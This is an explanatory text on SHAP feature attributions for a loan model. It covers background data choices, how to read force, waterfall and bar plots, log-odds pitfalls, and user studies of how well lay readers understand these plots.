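Using the raw data without smoothing can fail completely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whose every value is unique in the data, such as an income of 40,127. Any one of her features is enough to identify her and determine the prediction. The first feature revealed therefore gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of random noise gave body mass index and sex identical contributions. Averaging over similar people instead of identical ones helps, but nobody knows how similar they should be, and the contributions depend on that choice.

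Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the right rule depends on the purpose, and tested this on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lending platform, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced the top ones with their averages, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The loan test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interventional ranking was bound to do well. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is by definition the change in the prediction when the feature is replaced with its average. The gene result also depends on the type of model, since interventional values recovered more of the true genes when the researchers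 switched to one that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

Users willing to assume more have further options. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a diagram of which features influence which others, and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. If education raises income, for example, education gets credit for its direct effect and for its effect through income. The result depends on the diagram, and for most loan data people would disagree about how to draw it.

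For a lender explaining its own decision, the interventional rule is the better default because the applicant is asking about the lender's model, not the economy. Sarpong and Commey recommend it for tabular data and suggest also discussing conditional values when features are linked by construction, as age and life stage are. A plot can also combine closely linked features into one segment. Aas and colleagues proposed summing the contributions of dependent features and showing the total. For the two copies of income, that total is 10 under either rule, and the applicant doesn't have to wonder why a tax record appears in her plot.

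### How many background cases

Averaging over all past applicants may take too long, so programs usually draw a sample. The SHAP documentation describes 100 to 1,000 cases as generally adequate, according to *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which explains a model of unwanted signal in a space telescope's camera. Using more than 250 cases brought no improvement in that project, but other models need more.

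In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how the number of background cases affects explanations of a neural network that predicts deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. For each size, they drew 100 different background samples and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each one. The variance of the contribution of age, summed over these admissions, was 153 with 100 background cases, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The standard deviation with 1,000 cases was therefore just over a quarter of that with 100. The ranking of features over all admissions also became more stable, rising from 0.43 to 0.64 on a score where 1 means that neighbouring features always keep their order. Features in the middle of the ranking moved the most. The study used only one dataset and one network.

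In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, using the same model but a new sample of 100 background cases each time. For one type of neural network, trained on a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the usual top feature came first in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Some of the variation may come from the sampling of feature groups, which the researchers could not fully control.

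The contributions changed little in these tests, but their order changed because several were so close in size that a small shift could swap them. When a lender writes "the main reason was your existing debt", a second run might have ranked a different feature first. Fixing the random seed, so that the program draws the same sample every time, makes the lender's statement repeatable but no more accurate.

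Replacing the background data with a few weighted cluster centres also makes results consistent across runs, but they often differ from the results with the full background data. Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features under each method with those from the full data, using a decision tree on the large credit dataset. With cluster centres, 89% of explanations differed by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6% with random samples. A safer approach is to repeat the calculation with several random samples, increase their size until the feature ranking is stable, and describe any features that still swap ranks as about equally important.

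### When two explanations disagree

Two explanations of one prediction can also differ because they come from different methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median correlation below 0.5 between their rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement isn't due to error. In their example, a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. If both are 0 in the baseline, each feature gets half the credit, but if the first is already 1 there, the second gets all of it.

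They suggest checking possible causes of a difference in order before concluding that two methods truly disagree. The first check is whether both methods divide the input into the same features and explain the same output, since one may use probabilities and the other log-odds. The next step is to compare their baselines and value functions, and then to estimate each method's sampling error by comparing its result with a longer run. An applicant who receives two conflicting explanations can't make these checks unless the lender has recorded its choices.

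### What the lender should write down, and for whom

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. The entries on the right are invented examples for a lender that uses a model made of decision trees.

| Item to report | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Trees trained on loans from 2020 to 2024; the output is the probability of default |
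| Features and display | Twelve application fields; contributions below 1 point appear together as "other" |
| Baseline | 500 applicants drawn at random from 2024, approved and rejected |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Sampling of feature groups | None, because the tree algorithm is exact |
| Conditions met | Contributions add up to the prediction; unused features get zero |
| Error and randomness | Range of each contribution over 20 fresh backgrounds |
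| Sanity check | Contributions change when the model learns from shuffled outcomes |
| Faithfulness and stability | Effect of replacing the top features; change in contributions for near-identical applicants |
| Known weaknesses | Age and income are correlated, so some of the averaged cases are unrealistic |

Most of the detail in this section is for auditors and researchers. A lay reader needs to know the baseline and the value function (how the model's output is calculated when some features are unknown), explained in words that require no knowledge of statistics. An applicant learns very little from "Base value: 15%". The lender could instead write, "We start from 15%, the average risk our model gives to 500 people who applied in 2024, including people we refused." The applicant then knows that the starting point is neither zero nor the limit for approval, and that she is being compared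 with refused applicants as well as successful ones.

The lender needs another sentence to explain what "unknown" means. For an interventional plot, it could write, "To measure the effect of your income, we ran the model with other applicants' incomes in place of yours, in many combinations with your other details." For a conditional plot, the lender would have to warn the applicant that a detail can appear even if the model never uses it, because it reveals something about details the model does use. Without that warning, an applicant whose tax record gets 5 points would reasonably believe that the model had used it, and might spend weeks disputing a record that had no effect on the decision.

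## Drawing a force plot and reading it

In the loan example, the base value is a 20% risk of default. The applicant's missed payment adds 18 percentage points, her short employment adds 8 and her savings subtract 10, which gives a predicted risk of 36%. A force plot shows all this on one horizontal bar above an axis, with risk increasing from left to right. The plot is harder to read than it looks because the program builds the bar outwards from the prediction rather than from the base value.

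### Where the segments go

The program starts at the prediction, 36, and places the contributions that raised the risk to its left as red segments, end to end, with the largest first. The missed payment covers 18 points, from 36 down to 18, and short employment covers the next 8, from 18 down to 10. Contributions that lowered the risk go to the right of 36 in blue. Savings is the only one, and its segment runs from 36 to 46. The whole bar therefore runs from 10 to 46, and red meets blue at the prediction.

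A small mark just above the bar shows the base value of 20. Here it falls inside the red segment for the missed payment, 2 points from the segment's left edge. With other numbers it would fall elsewhere, because the base value has no special connection with that feature.

The software library shapiq, whose force plot is adapted from SHAP's, produces this layout. It also shapes the edges of the segments into arrowheads, with red ones pointing right and blue ones pointing left, towards the prediction. The tick marks are above the bar, the prediction is in bold above them, and the feature names are below the bar.

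The left end of the bar, at 10, is the base value minus the 10 points for savings, and the right end, at 46, is the base value plus the 26 red points, so neither end marks the base value. An end of the bar coincides with the base value only when all the contributions have the same sign. For an applicant whose single contribution is +16, for example, the bar would be entirely red and run from 20 to 36. Someone who assumes that every bar starts at the average would read the average risk in the first plot as 10% instead of 20%.

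The bar's length is the total size of the contributions, 18 + 8 + 10 = 36 points, which equals the prediction here only by coincidence. The applicant with a single contribution of +16 has the same base value and prediction, but her bar is less than half as long because she has no contributions in the opposite direction. A long bar therefore means that the contributions are large, and it doesn't show how confident the model is.

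### A correct reading

The plot is easiest to read in this order:

1. Find out what the axis measures. Here it is the predicted risk of default in percent, so higher is worse for the applicant.
2. Read the prediction where red meets blue: 36%.
3. Find the mark for the base value: 20%. The segments have to account for the difference of 16 points.
4. Compare the lengths of the red segments. The missed payment added 18 points and short employment added 8, which makes 26.
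5. Do the same for blue. Savings took off 10 points.
6. Check the sum: 20 + 26 − 10 = 36.

A segment's length shows the size of a feature's contribution, but its position on the axis also depends on the other contributions. The segment for short employment runs from 10 to 18, which does not mean that short employment goes with a risk of 10 to 18%. If the missed payment had contributed less, the same segment would lie elsewhere.

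The labels can also mislead. A label typically gives a feature's name and the applicant's value for it, such as "missed payment = 1". The 1 is the code for "yes", not the size of the contribution, which the reader has to estimate from the axis.

*Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection in Alzheimer's disease* includes a force plot whose caption gives one participant's prediction as 0.26 and the base value as 0.4475. The prediction is 0.1875 below the base value, so the blue segments must be longer in total than the red ones by that amount, whatever the individual features are.

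The lender could explain the whole plot to the loan applicant in one sentence: "Our model puts your risk of default at 36%, against an average of 20% for the applicants we compared you with, because your missed payment added 18 percentage points, your short time in your job added 8, and your savings took off 10." Here "added" means relative to the average. Her risk would not necessarily be 18 points lower without the missed payment, and the lender would have to run the model again to find out what it would be.

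### Colours and directions

Red marks whatever raised the model's output, even when a higher output is good news. If the lender's model predicted the chance of repayment instead of default, the base value would be 80% and the prediction 64%. Savings would now be red, from 54 to 64, followed by the missed payment in blue from 64 to 82 and short employment in blue from 82 to 90. For the same applicant and evidence, the plot would be a mirror image of the first with the colours swapped. A reader who takes red to mean "bad" would interpret the first plot correctly but misread the effect of every feature in the second.

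Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, point out that the colours also reverse a common chart convention, in which red marks negative values and blue marks positive ones. According to SHAP's *Force Plot Colors*, users can choose from eight named colour pairs or supply any other two colours, the first for positive SHAP values and the second for negative ones. A lender could choose orange and purple to avoid suggesting good and bad, but the applicant would then need a key.

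The direction is also confusing because positive contributions are on the left of the prediction and push it to the right. Most charts with positive and negative bars, including SHAP's own bar chart, put positive values on the right, so someone used to them may assume that the features on the left lowered the risk. The heading above the bar in shapiq's version could reinforce this mistake. Its words describe the direction of the push, so the red "higher" is on the left, over the lower numbers on the axis, and the blue "lower" is on the right, over the higher numbers. Collaris and colleagues tried putting the positive segments on the right, as if they were pulling the prediction instead of pushing it, but this brought no notable improvement.

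Naming the outcomes removes some of the ambiguity. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) explain in the caption of one patient's plot that features on the left push the prediction towards mortality and those on the right towards survival. The lender could similarly replace "higher" and "lower" with "more likely to default" and "less likely to default".

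### Features without labels

A force plot has little room for text, so the program leaves out the labels of small contributions but still draws their segments in the bar. According to the SHAP documentation, a feature gets a label only if its contribution is larger than 5% of the total size of all contributions. In the loan example, the total is 36 points, so the threshold is 1.8 points and all three features get labels.

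Features too small to be labelled can together make a large contribution. Suppose the lender's model had ten more features, each adding 1 point to this applicant's risk. The prediction would be 46% and the total size of the contributions 46 points, so the limit for a label would be 2.3 points. None of the ten would get a label, although together they contribute 10 points, more than short employment does. They would appear on the plot as a band of thin red slivers from 10 to 20. A reader who adds up only the labelled features would get 20 + 18 + 8 − 10 = 36, which is 10 points below the prediction.

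Lowering the limit brings the labels back, but the plot soon runs out of room for them. In the SHAP documentation's example of a crime-rate model with 101 features, the horizontal format cannot show all the significant ones clearly. Combining the small contributions into one segment, with a label such as "ten other details", would be better for an applicant. The lender should also test the limit on its own software, because not every program calculates it the same way. The code in shapiq leaves the largest segment on each side out of the total, so its limit in the original loan example would be 0.4 points instead of 1.8.

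### Which outcome the plot explains

Some models predict probabilities for more than two outcomes. A lender's model might give the probabilities that an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Each feature then has three SHAP values, one for each outcome, and a force plot can show the values for only one outcome at a time. Since the three probabilities always add up to 100%, a feature's three contributions add up to zero. If a missed payment adds 18 points to the probability of default, it might subtract 15 from the probability of repaying on time and 3 from the probability of repaying late.

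An example in the SHAP documentation uses a model that sorts iris flowers into three species. The plot explains the output for one species, setosa. For this flower, all four measurements push that output towards zero, so the whole bar is blue. The same measurements must have raised the probability of at least one of the other two species, and a plot for that species would contain red. The all-blue bar does not mean that the prediction was uncertain or that the measurements counted against all three species.

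With only two outcomes, it is easy to plot the wrong one by accident. Some versions of the library return a list with one set of SHAP values per outcome, and the programmer has to choose a set by its position. Choosing the first set instead of the second produces the mirror image described above. A worse mistake is to combine the base value for repayment, 80%, with the contributions to default. The plot then shows a prediction of 80 + 26 − 10 = 96%, which is neither the risk of default nor the chance of repayment.

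This error is not visible on the plot. SHAP's function for drawing it takes the base value and the contributions as inputs, but not the model's prediction, so the number in bold is just their sum. The documentation of fastshap, an R package, warns that when contributions are approximate, the output value on the plot "will not make much sense" unless the user adjusts them to add up correctly. *Force plots*, from the data platform Snowflake, explains that the base value on its plots is 0 unless the user supplies another one. With a base value of 0, the loan example would show a prediction of 16%, and the red segments would start at an impossible risk of −10%. Before sending out a plot, the lender should compare the number in bold with the model's actual prediction.

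### Many applicants in one plot

SHAP can also combine the force plots for many cases. It turns each bar by 90 degrees, so that the axis runs upwards, and places the bars side by side as thin columns. In each column, red is at the bottom, blue is at the top, and they meet at the height of the prediction. Across hundreds of applicants, these meeting points form a jagged line between a red area and a blue one.

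A column with more red can have a lower prediction. The first applicant's column would be red from 10 to 36 and blue from 36 to 46. If another applicant had the same base value and a single contribution of +20, her column would be red from 20 to 40. She would have less red than the first applicant (20 points instead of 26) but a higher predicted risk (40 instead of 36).

The horizontal axis is also easy to misread, because a line that rises and falls from left to right looks like a change over time. In most uses each column is a different person, and the order depends on a setting. If the program places similar applicants next to each other, the plot has smooth hills that reflect only the sorting. The columns do show change over time when they are predictions for the same person in date order, so the plot needs a caption that states the order.

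### Log-odds

The loan example is in percentage points, but SHAP uses log-odds by default for some classifiers. According to the guide to SHAP's *waterfall plot*, these include classifiers built with XGBoost, a program for making tree models. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or one unpaid loan for every four repaid. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of 1/4, which is −1.386. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds is 0, so a negative value means a probability below one half. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, the contributions can add up to any total and still convert to a probability between 0% and 100%.

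A plot in raw log-odds is hard for a lay reader to use. For example, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) explains a prediction with log-odds of −6.75 that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. This is a probability of about 0.12%, which most lay readers couldn't work out from the log-odds alone.

The force plot therefore has an option called "logit", which converts the log-odds on the axis into probabilities. According to the SHAP documentation, the conversion applies to the tick labels. The segments keep the lengths they had in log-odds, so segments of equal length can stand for very different changes in probability. Suppose an applicant starts from a base value of 20% and has three features that each contribute +1.386. Each contribution multiplies the odds by four:

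| Contributions added | Log-odds | Odds of default | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.386 | 1 to 4 | 20% | |
| one | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | +30 points |
| two | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 80% | +30 points |
| three | 2.773 | 16 to 1 | 94% | +14 points |

The three red segments have the same length because the three features contribute equally, and any of them could have been placed next to the prediction. The tick labels at the segments' edges are 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. A reader could easily make the mistake of thinking that the feature next to the prediction mattered about half as much as the others, because its segment covers only 14 percentage points and theirs cover 30 each.

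The conversion fails more visibly when some contributions are negative. Suppose the base value is again 20%, or −1.386 in log-odds, existing debt contributes +2.773 and savings contribute −1.386. These sum to 0, so the prediction is 50%. On the plot, the red segment for debt runs from the 6% tick label to the 50% label, and the blue segment for savings runs from 50% to 80%. Subtracting the labels gives +44 points for debt and −30 for savings. Adding these to the base value gives 34% instead of the predicted 50%.

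The number of percentage points a contribution adds or removes depends on what came before it, so no way of reading the axis would solve this. If debt comes first, it raises the risk by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, and savings then lower it by 30. If savings come first, they lower the risk by 14 points to 6%, and debt then raises it by 44. To get contributions in percentage points, the lender has to compute new SHAP values for the probability itself. If the background data consist of a single applicant with a risk of 20%, the new values are the averages over the two orders, +52 for debt and −22 for savings, which add up to the difference of 30 points.

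The label on the base value can also mislead readers. A user on an XGBoost discussion forum asked why the base value, once converted to a probability, did not match the average outcome in the training data. The library averages the log-odds first, and the plot then converts that average to a probability. If two background applicants have risks of 2% and 38%, their average risk is 20%, but their average log-odds is −2.19, which converts to 10%. In a SHAP example that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the base value of −2.43 converts to about 8%, although nearly a quarter of the people in the dataset earn that much. A lender that describes such a base value as "the average risk of our applicants" gives the applicant a wrong figure.

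The option also has to match the scale of the SHAP values. If the values are already on the probability scale, "logit" converts them a second time, and the loan applicant's 0.36 becomes 0.59. The tick labels still look like plausible probabilities, so the error is easy to miss.

For a lay reader, the lender should compute the SHAP values directly on the probability scale. SHAP can do this for tree models with the interventional rule, and "added 18 percentage points" is then literally true of the segment. Log-odds are still useful to an analyst, particularly for very small or very large risks. A change from 0.1% to 1% raises the odds tenfold but would hardly show on a plot in percentage points. The SHAP documentation advises against using the logit display to look for outliers, because the conversion distorts the size of predictions.

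### The same numbers as a waterfall plot and a bar chart

A waterfall plot gives each feature its own row and starts each bar where the previous one ended. SHAP's version starts from the base value at the bottom and puts the smallest contribution first. For the loan applicant, short employment raises the total from 20 to 28, savings lower it to 18, and the missed payment raises it to 36 at the top. A bar chart also has one row per feature, but every bar starts from zero.

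| | Force plot | Waterfall plot | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 18 to 36 | 18 to 36 | 0 to 18 |
| Savings | 36 to 46 | 28 to 18 | 0 to −10 |
| Short employment | 10 to 18 | 20 to 28 | 0 to 8 |
| Base value | Mark at 20, inside a red segment | Start of the bottom bar | Not shown |
| Prediction | Where red meets blue | End of the top bar | Not shown |

The force plot makes it easiest to see the two sides of the case. All 26 points against the applicant are in one red block, and the 10 points in her favour are in one blue block. Features on opposite sides are harder to compare. Savings and short employment differ by only 2 points, but their segments start from different places and are separated by the missed payment.

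The waterfall plot shows the addition step by step, so a reader can follow it from 20 to 36 without working out why the bar starts at 10. But she has to read upwards, which Collaris and colleagues consider unusual for a chart, and the intermediate totals can look like predictions. For example, the total after short employment is 28%, but the average prediction when only short employment is known is 26%, because the 8 points for short employment are an average over all the orders in which features can be added. The rows are sorted by size, not by the order in which the model used the features.

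The waterfall plot also merges the smallest contributions into one row if it would otherwise exceed its default limit of ten rows. If two of these contributions are +3 and −3, they cancel out, and the reader can't tell that either feature had an effect. A force plot would show them as thin segments at opposite ends of the bar, though they might not be labeled.

The bar chart is the simplest of the three and the best for comparing individual features, since all the bars start from the same line. The missed payment clearly has the largest effect, and savings have a slightly larger effect than short employment. But an applicant who sees only the bars at +18, −10 and +8 doesn't know whether her risk is 36% or 76%, or what baseline the contributions are measured from. The lender can supply both facts in a title, such as "Why your risk is 36% and not the average of 20%". Experiments with readers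 could test whether the extra information in the other two charts helps people more than it confuses them.

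## Testing whether lay readers can read the plot

If a loan applicant says she understands her force plot, a researcher can check by asking her questions that the plot answers. For a rank question, she names the feature that contributed most, which here is the missed payment. For a sign question, she says whether savings raised or lowered the predicted risk. For a sum question, she adds the contributions of the missed payment and short employment, which total 26 percentage points.

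The number of correct answers means little unless the researcher knows how many guessing would get right. With four options and one correct answer, guessing is right 25% of the time. If readers have to tick every correct option out of four, there are 15 possible selections, so a random selection is right about 7% of the time. Readers can also answer from general knowledge. Most people would say that a missed payment raises the risk of default whether or not they can read the plot. A researcher can disguise the features to prevent this, or measure its effect by giving the same questions to a group that sees no plot.

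Many studies also ask readers to rate their own understanding, usually on a 5- or 7-point scale. These ratings are easy to collect, but a reader who mistakes the left end of the bar for the average risk has no way of noticing the error and may give her understanding the highest rating.

In another common test, people study some cases with explanations and then guess the model's decisions in new ones. A low score is hard to interpret because the person may have misread the charts, or may have read them correctly and still found the model too complicated to work out from a few examples.

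### Nine questions about house prices

Collaris and colleagues used questions with known answers to compare force plots with waterfall plots and bar charts. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required good English, no visual impairment and at least a bachelor's degree. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 267 participants.

The charts explained a model's price estimates for two houses in Boston. The model used 12 features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms, and was trained on data from the 1970s. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, one for each house, and the researchers varied the order of the charts and houses. After each chart, participants answered nine questions in random order: two on rank, four on sign and three on sums. One sum question asked for the combined effect of two features.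 The other two asked which features would take the price above a given amount.

The researchers analysed 4,794 answers with a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of a correct answer. The percentages below are probabilities for a typical participant, not raw scores. They are calculated from the published coefficients and averaged over the first and second chart.

| Question type | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
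|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (2 questions) | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign (4 questions) | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Sum (3 questions) | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Participants scored about 10 percentage points lower on rank questions with the force plot than with the bar chart, and the regression leaves little doubt that this gap is real. They scored 9 points lower on sum questions, though that gap is less certain, and no lower on sign questions. Over all nine questions, a separate analysis put the force plot about 6 points behind, or roughly half a question. The force plot therefore made an easy task somewhat harder. Participants also took longer to answer the rank questions with a force plot and rated it as less informative than the bar chart.

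Readers' trouble ranking features is unsurprising because the plot's segments, unlike the bars in a bar chart, don't share a starting line.

The waterfall plot was expected to do better than the bar chart on sums because it shows the total after each step. Averaged over both rounds, it had no significant advantage. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra information may help readers while the effort of using it hinders them. The researchers planned their sample to detect medium-sized differences, so the two charts may still differ a little. On rank, the waterfall plot's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points below the bar chart's to 5 points above it.

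### The first plot and the second

The force plot's disadvantage on sum questions depended on whether people saw it first or second. If the regression codes the two rounds as −0.5 and +0.5, as is usual, its coefficients imply that people answered 34% of sum questions correctly when the force plot came first, compared with 52% when the bar chart did. The implied figure for either chart when it came second is about 46%.

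Collaris and colleagues write that the force plot's deficit disappears in the second round. The coefficients support this for sums but not clearly for rank, where the force plot rises from about 74% to 80% and the bar chart from 82% to 92%. The estimate of how the gap changed is too imprecise to show whether it persisted.

Everyone who saw a force plot second had already answered nine questions about a bar chart or a waterfall plot. The practice may have helped, or they may have learned from the simpler chart what a contribution is. Practice alone doesn't fully explain the improvement, because scores on sums with the bar chart didn't rise in the second round. A loan officer who sees force plots every day might therefore overcome part of the difficulty. The first-round results are a better guide to how well an applicant would understand a single plot sent with a refusal letter.

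### The redesign and the experts

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 279 new participants and two redesigned charts. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, and the new force plot had the positive contributions on the right. The bar chart stayed the same.

According to the regression, the force plot's score on rank questions hardly changed after the redesign. It was no longer much worse than the bar chart because people did worse with the bar chart. The bar chart had not been redesigned, so the new participants may have been a little less accurate or less careful. The evidence that the gap narrowed at all is also weak. Collaris and colleagues describe the force plot as consistently worse and recommend avoiding it. That is reasonable advice for a lender who can just as easily print a bar chart, but the first experiment supports it better than the second.

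Neither experience with charts nor experience with AI improved scores on any particular chart, although the researchers had expected both to help people get more out of the complicated displays. Across all 546 participants, those who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. The effect was small and knowledge was self-reported, but lenders still have no reason from this result to assume that staff who have taken a course on AI can read a force plot without help.

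### A question the chart cannot answer

One of the four sign questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. Participants could answer that the price would rise, fall or stay the same, or that they could not tell. "Could not tell" was the correct answer, but 91% chose a rise or a fall.

A contribution compares a house with the average and doesn't show what a change would do. For a house in an area with very little crime, the crime rate may add to the predicted price, although a higher crime rate would probably lower the price. A reader who takes a positive contribution to mean "more of this raises the price" would wrongly conclude that more crime makes the house more expensive.

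Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants used common sense instead, reasoning that more crime must make a house cheaper. These participants may well be right about the model, but they could mistakenly believe they read this from the chart, and then trust the chart in the same way when common sense can't guide them.

This question also makes people look worse at reading signs than they were, because at most 9% can have answered it correctly. If all four sign questions averaged about 44%, the other three must have averaged around 56%.

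Another sign question asked which features would increase the predicted price if the model did not consider them. The expected answer was presumably the features with negative contributions, but the sign of a contribution doesn't always show which way the prediction would move without that feature. In the sickness score example, fever and cough each contribute +1, yet removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The sum questions about reaching a certain price have a similar weakness, because adding some of the contributions to the base value does not always give the model's average prediction when only those features are known. A participant who understood SHAP very well might have hesitated over questions that others found easy.

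Many participants seem to have struggled with one of these sum questions because they missed the word "minimal". It asked them to choose, from all 12 features, the smallest set that would take the price above a given amount. When the researchers checked the answers again without requiring the smallest set, 52% were correct. The main results stayed the same when they repeated their analysis without this question and the one about increasing a feature.

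### How far the result applies

The experiment used one model, two houses and a prediction in dollars. Collaris and colleagues expect similar results for models that predict a category, such as "will default", but they did not test this. The axis of those plots can show log-odds or unevenly spaced probabilities, and either would probably make the arithmetic much harder. All the participants had degrees, which many loan applicants do not, and none had anything at stake. An applicant would have a stronger reason to study the plot carefully, but she might also be upset or in a hurry.

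Layout is another possible explanation for the force plot's low scores. It was the only horizontal display of the three, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find a vertical list of features easier to read. If so, the problem is having to pick out names along a single bar, and the idea of opposing forces may not confuse readers. A vertical force plot with one label per line would be a good test of this.

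None of the nine questions asked directly for the predicted price or the base value, which a force plot shows and a plain bar chart leaves out. The experiment therefore didn't directly test whether displaying these values helps readers, and its results can't show how many people would have mistaken the end of the bar for the average.

Every group saw a chart, so nobody knows how many participants could have guessed the answers about crime or the number of rooms without one. This matters less for comparing the three charts, because guessing would help with all of them.

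### Ratings and scores that disagree

In the house-price experiment, people who rated a chart as more informative also tended to score better. Earlier studies suggest that researchers shouldn't rely on this correlation.

In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) compared SHAP with three other ways of explaining a bank's loan decisions. LIME, like SHAP, gives each feature a number. Anchors produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the loan is approved", and DICE lists changes that would reverse the decision. The SHAP display had a stacked bar at the top, much like a force plot, but it differed from a standard force plot by adding a separate bar for each feature below.

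In an online test, 235 people each saw one kind of explanation for eight applications and then guessed the model's decisions on eight new ones without explanations. The 57 people who saw SHAP explanations got 3.52 right on average. The model had approved four of the new applications and rejected four, so answering "approved" every time would have scored 4. The Anchors group averaged 4.31, significantly better than the SHAP group. Yet the SHAP group rated their understanding at 5.17 out of 7, and ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups.

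Three people in the SHAP group complained that the positive and negative features kept changing sides. The display had shown the probability of approval for approved loans and the probability of rejection for rejected ones, so its meaning reversed whenever the decision changed. Meza Martínez changed it to always show the probability of rejection and ran another test with 252 new people. The SHAP group now averaged 5.54 correct answers out of 8, and the four groups no longer differed significantly. The fixed axis may have helped, but scores rose for all four methods, probably because the applications in the new test resembled one another.

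The SHAP group's scores went up by two points, but its average rating of understanding fell from 5.17 to 3.89. Meza Martínez suggests that the ratings fell because the new test used applications that were more likely to be rejected. A researcher who collected only ratings might have concluded that the improved display was harder to understand.

A much smaller experiment also found a gap between confidence and accuracy. *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025) describes it as preliminary, and it appears to be the study published as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values* (Cunha and Barbosa, 2024). The 11 respondents had a background in mathematics or statistics, so they were not typical lay readers. They classified patients as having a disease or not. The data were about diabetes, but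 to keep respondents from using what they knew about it, Cunha told them that the patients were extraterrestrials with an unknown disease and named the features "Symptom 1", "Symptom 2" and so on.

Respondents saw waterfall plots, bar charts or beeswarm plots (which show the contributions for many cases as clouds of dots), but none saw a force plot. Those with waterfall plots were the least likely to report low confidence, but only 25% of their classifications were correct, compared with 40.6% for bar charts and 37.5% for beeswarm plots. The sample was small, and these percentages probably correspond to 8 correct answers out of 32 for the waterfall plot and 13 out of 32 for the bar chart. The differences were not statistically significant.

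The scores are also a poor measure of how well respondents read the plot. The model had misclassified half of the patients, so someone who understood it perfectly and predicted its output every time would have scored 50%. Some respondents also weren't sure whether to give the true diagnosis or the model's. In the last part, respondents also had a written explanation of the plot, and their score dropped to 9%. But nobody classified either of the two new patients in that part correctly, so the patients were probably very hard to classify. The study gives a reason to be suspicious of confidence ratings, but it can't show which chart is best.

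In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, on 10 people new to machine learning and 10 experts. Everyone had to produce and interpret several kinds of explanation. Sixteen of the 20 completed the SHAP task, the lowest success rate of the five tasks that involved explanations. The task included operating the software, and the published rate combines both groups, so we can't tell how many beginners misread the chart. The beginners tended to rate the explanations more highly, while the experts were more likely to find them incomplete. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and the beginners may have given higher ratings only because they knew less about what was missing.

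### Where people look and what confuses them

After the online tests, Meza Martínez invited people to a laboratory and recorded their eye movements. Usable data came from 19 people, nearly all university students. Each saw one approved and one rejected application with every kind of explanation. With the SHAP display, they divided their attention fairly evenly between large and small contributions, whereas with LIME they concentrated more on the large ones. They also looked a lot at the base probability and the final probability, so these readers, at least, did not ignore the starting point. But eye tracking can't show how they understood it, since a person may look at a number for a long time because it is useful or because it makes no sense to them.

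In the interviews afterwards, five people said that the SHAP display confused them at first but became useful once they understood it. Three praised the stacked bar because it gave an overview of all the features. Three others thought some people would not know enough about probability to follow it, and one asked, "what do the numbers really mean?" These comments match the findings on house prices, where the force plot gave the worst results on sums in the first round. They also suggest that the opposing segments are of some use as a summary when readers can compare individual features elsewhere on the page.

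*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of SHAP and LIME, points out that SHAP draws long bars even when all the contributions are small, because the chart stretches to fill the available space. Two applicants could receive plots with equally long bars when one has contributions of 20 percentage points and the other has contributions of 2. Bar length indicates the size of contributions only if the plots share an axis, and an applicant with a single plot has nothing to compare it with. The lender could use the same axis range for everyone, but small contributions would then be hard to see.

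Schulze-Weddige and Zylowski (2022) examined a sales prediction model and explanation tools designed for AI experts in *User Study on the Effects Explainable AI Visualizations on Non-experts*. They found that the main obstacle was unfamiliarity, and concluded that laypeople understand explanations more easily in a format they already know. They favoured natural language because it states facts unambiguously. Judged by familiarity, the bar chart has an obvious advantage over the force plot, which few people will have seen before. Separate experiments are needed to test whether sentences work better than either chart.

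### Why the results for force plots differ

Very few of these studies tested an ordinary force plot. Cunha did not include one. Meza Martínez added separate bars that would have helped with the comparisons the house-price participants found difficult, so the good comments about that display are not evidence that a force plot works on its own.

Even when researchers test ordinary force plots, the result depends on what they ask. In the house-price experiment, researchers found no difference between the force plot and the bar chart on questions about sign, but a clear one on questions about rank. A force plot's rank also depends partly on which displays it is compared with. Collaris and colleagues compared it only with other charts of SHAP values, whereas Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ranked six displays by comprehension, including SHAP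 force and waterfall plots and the output of other methods such as LIME and Anchors.

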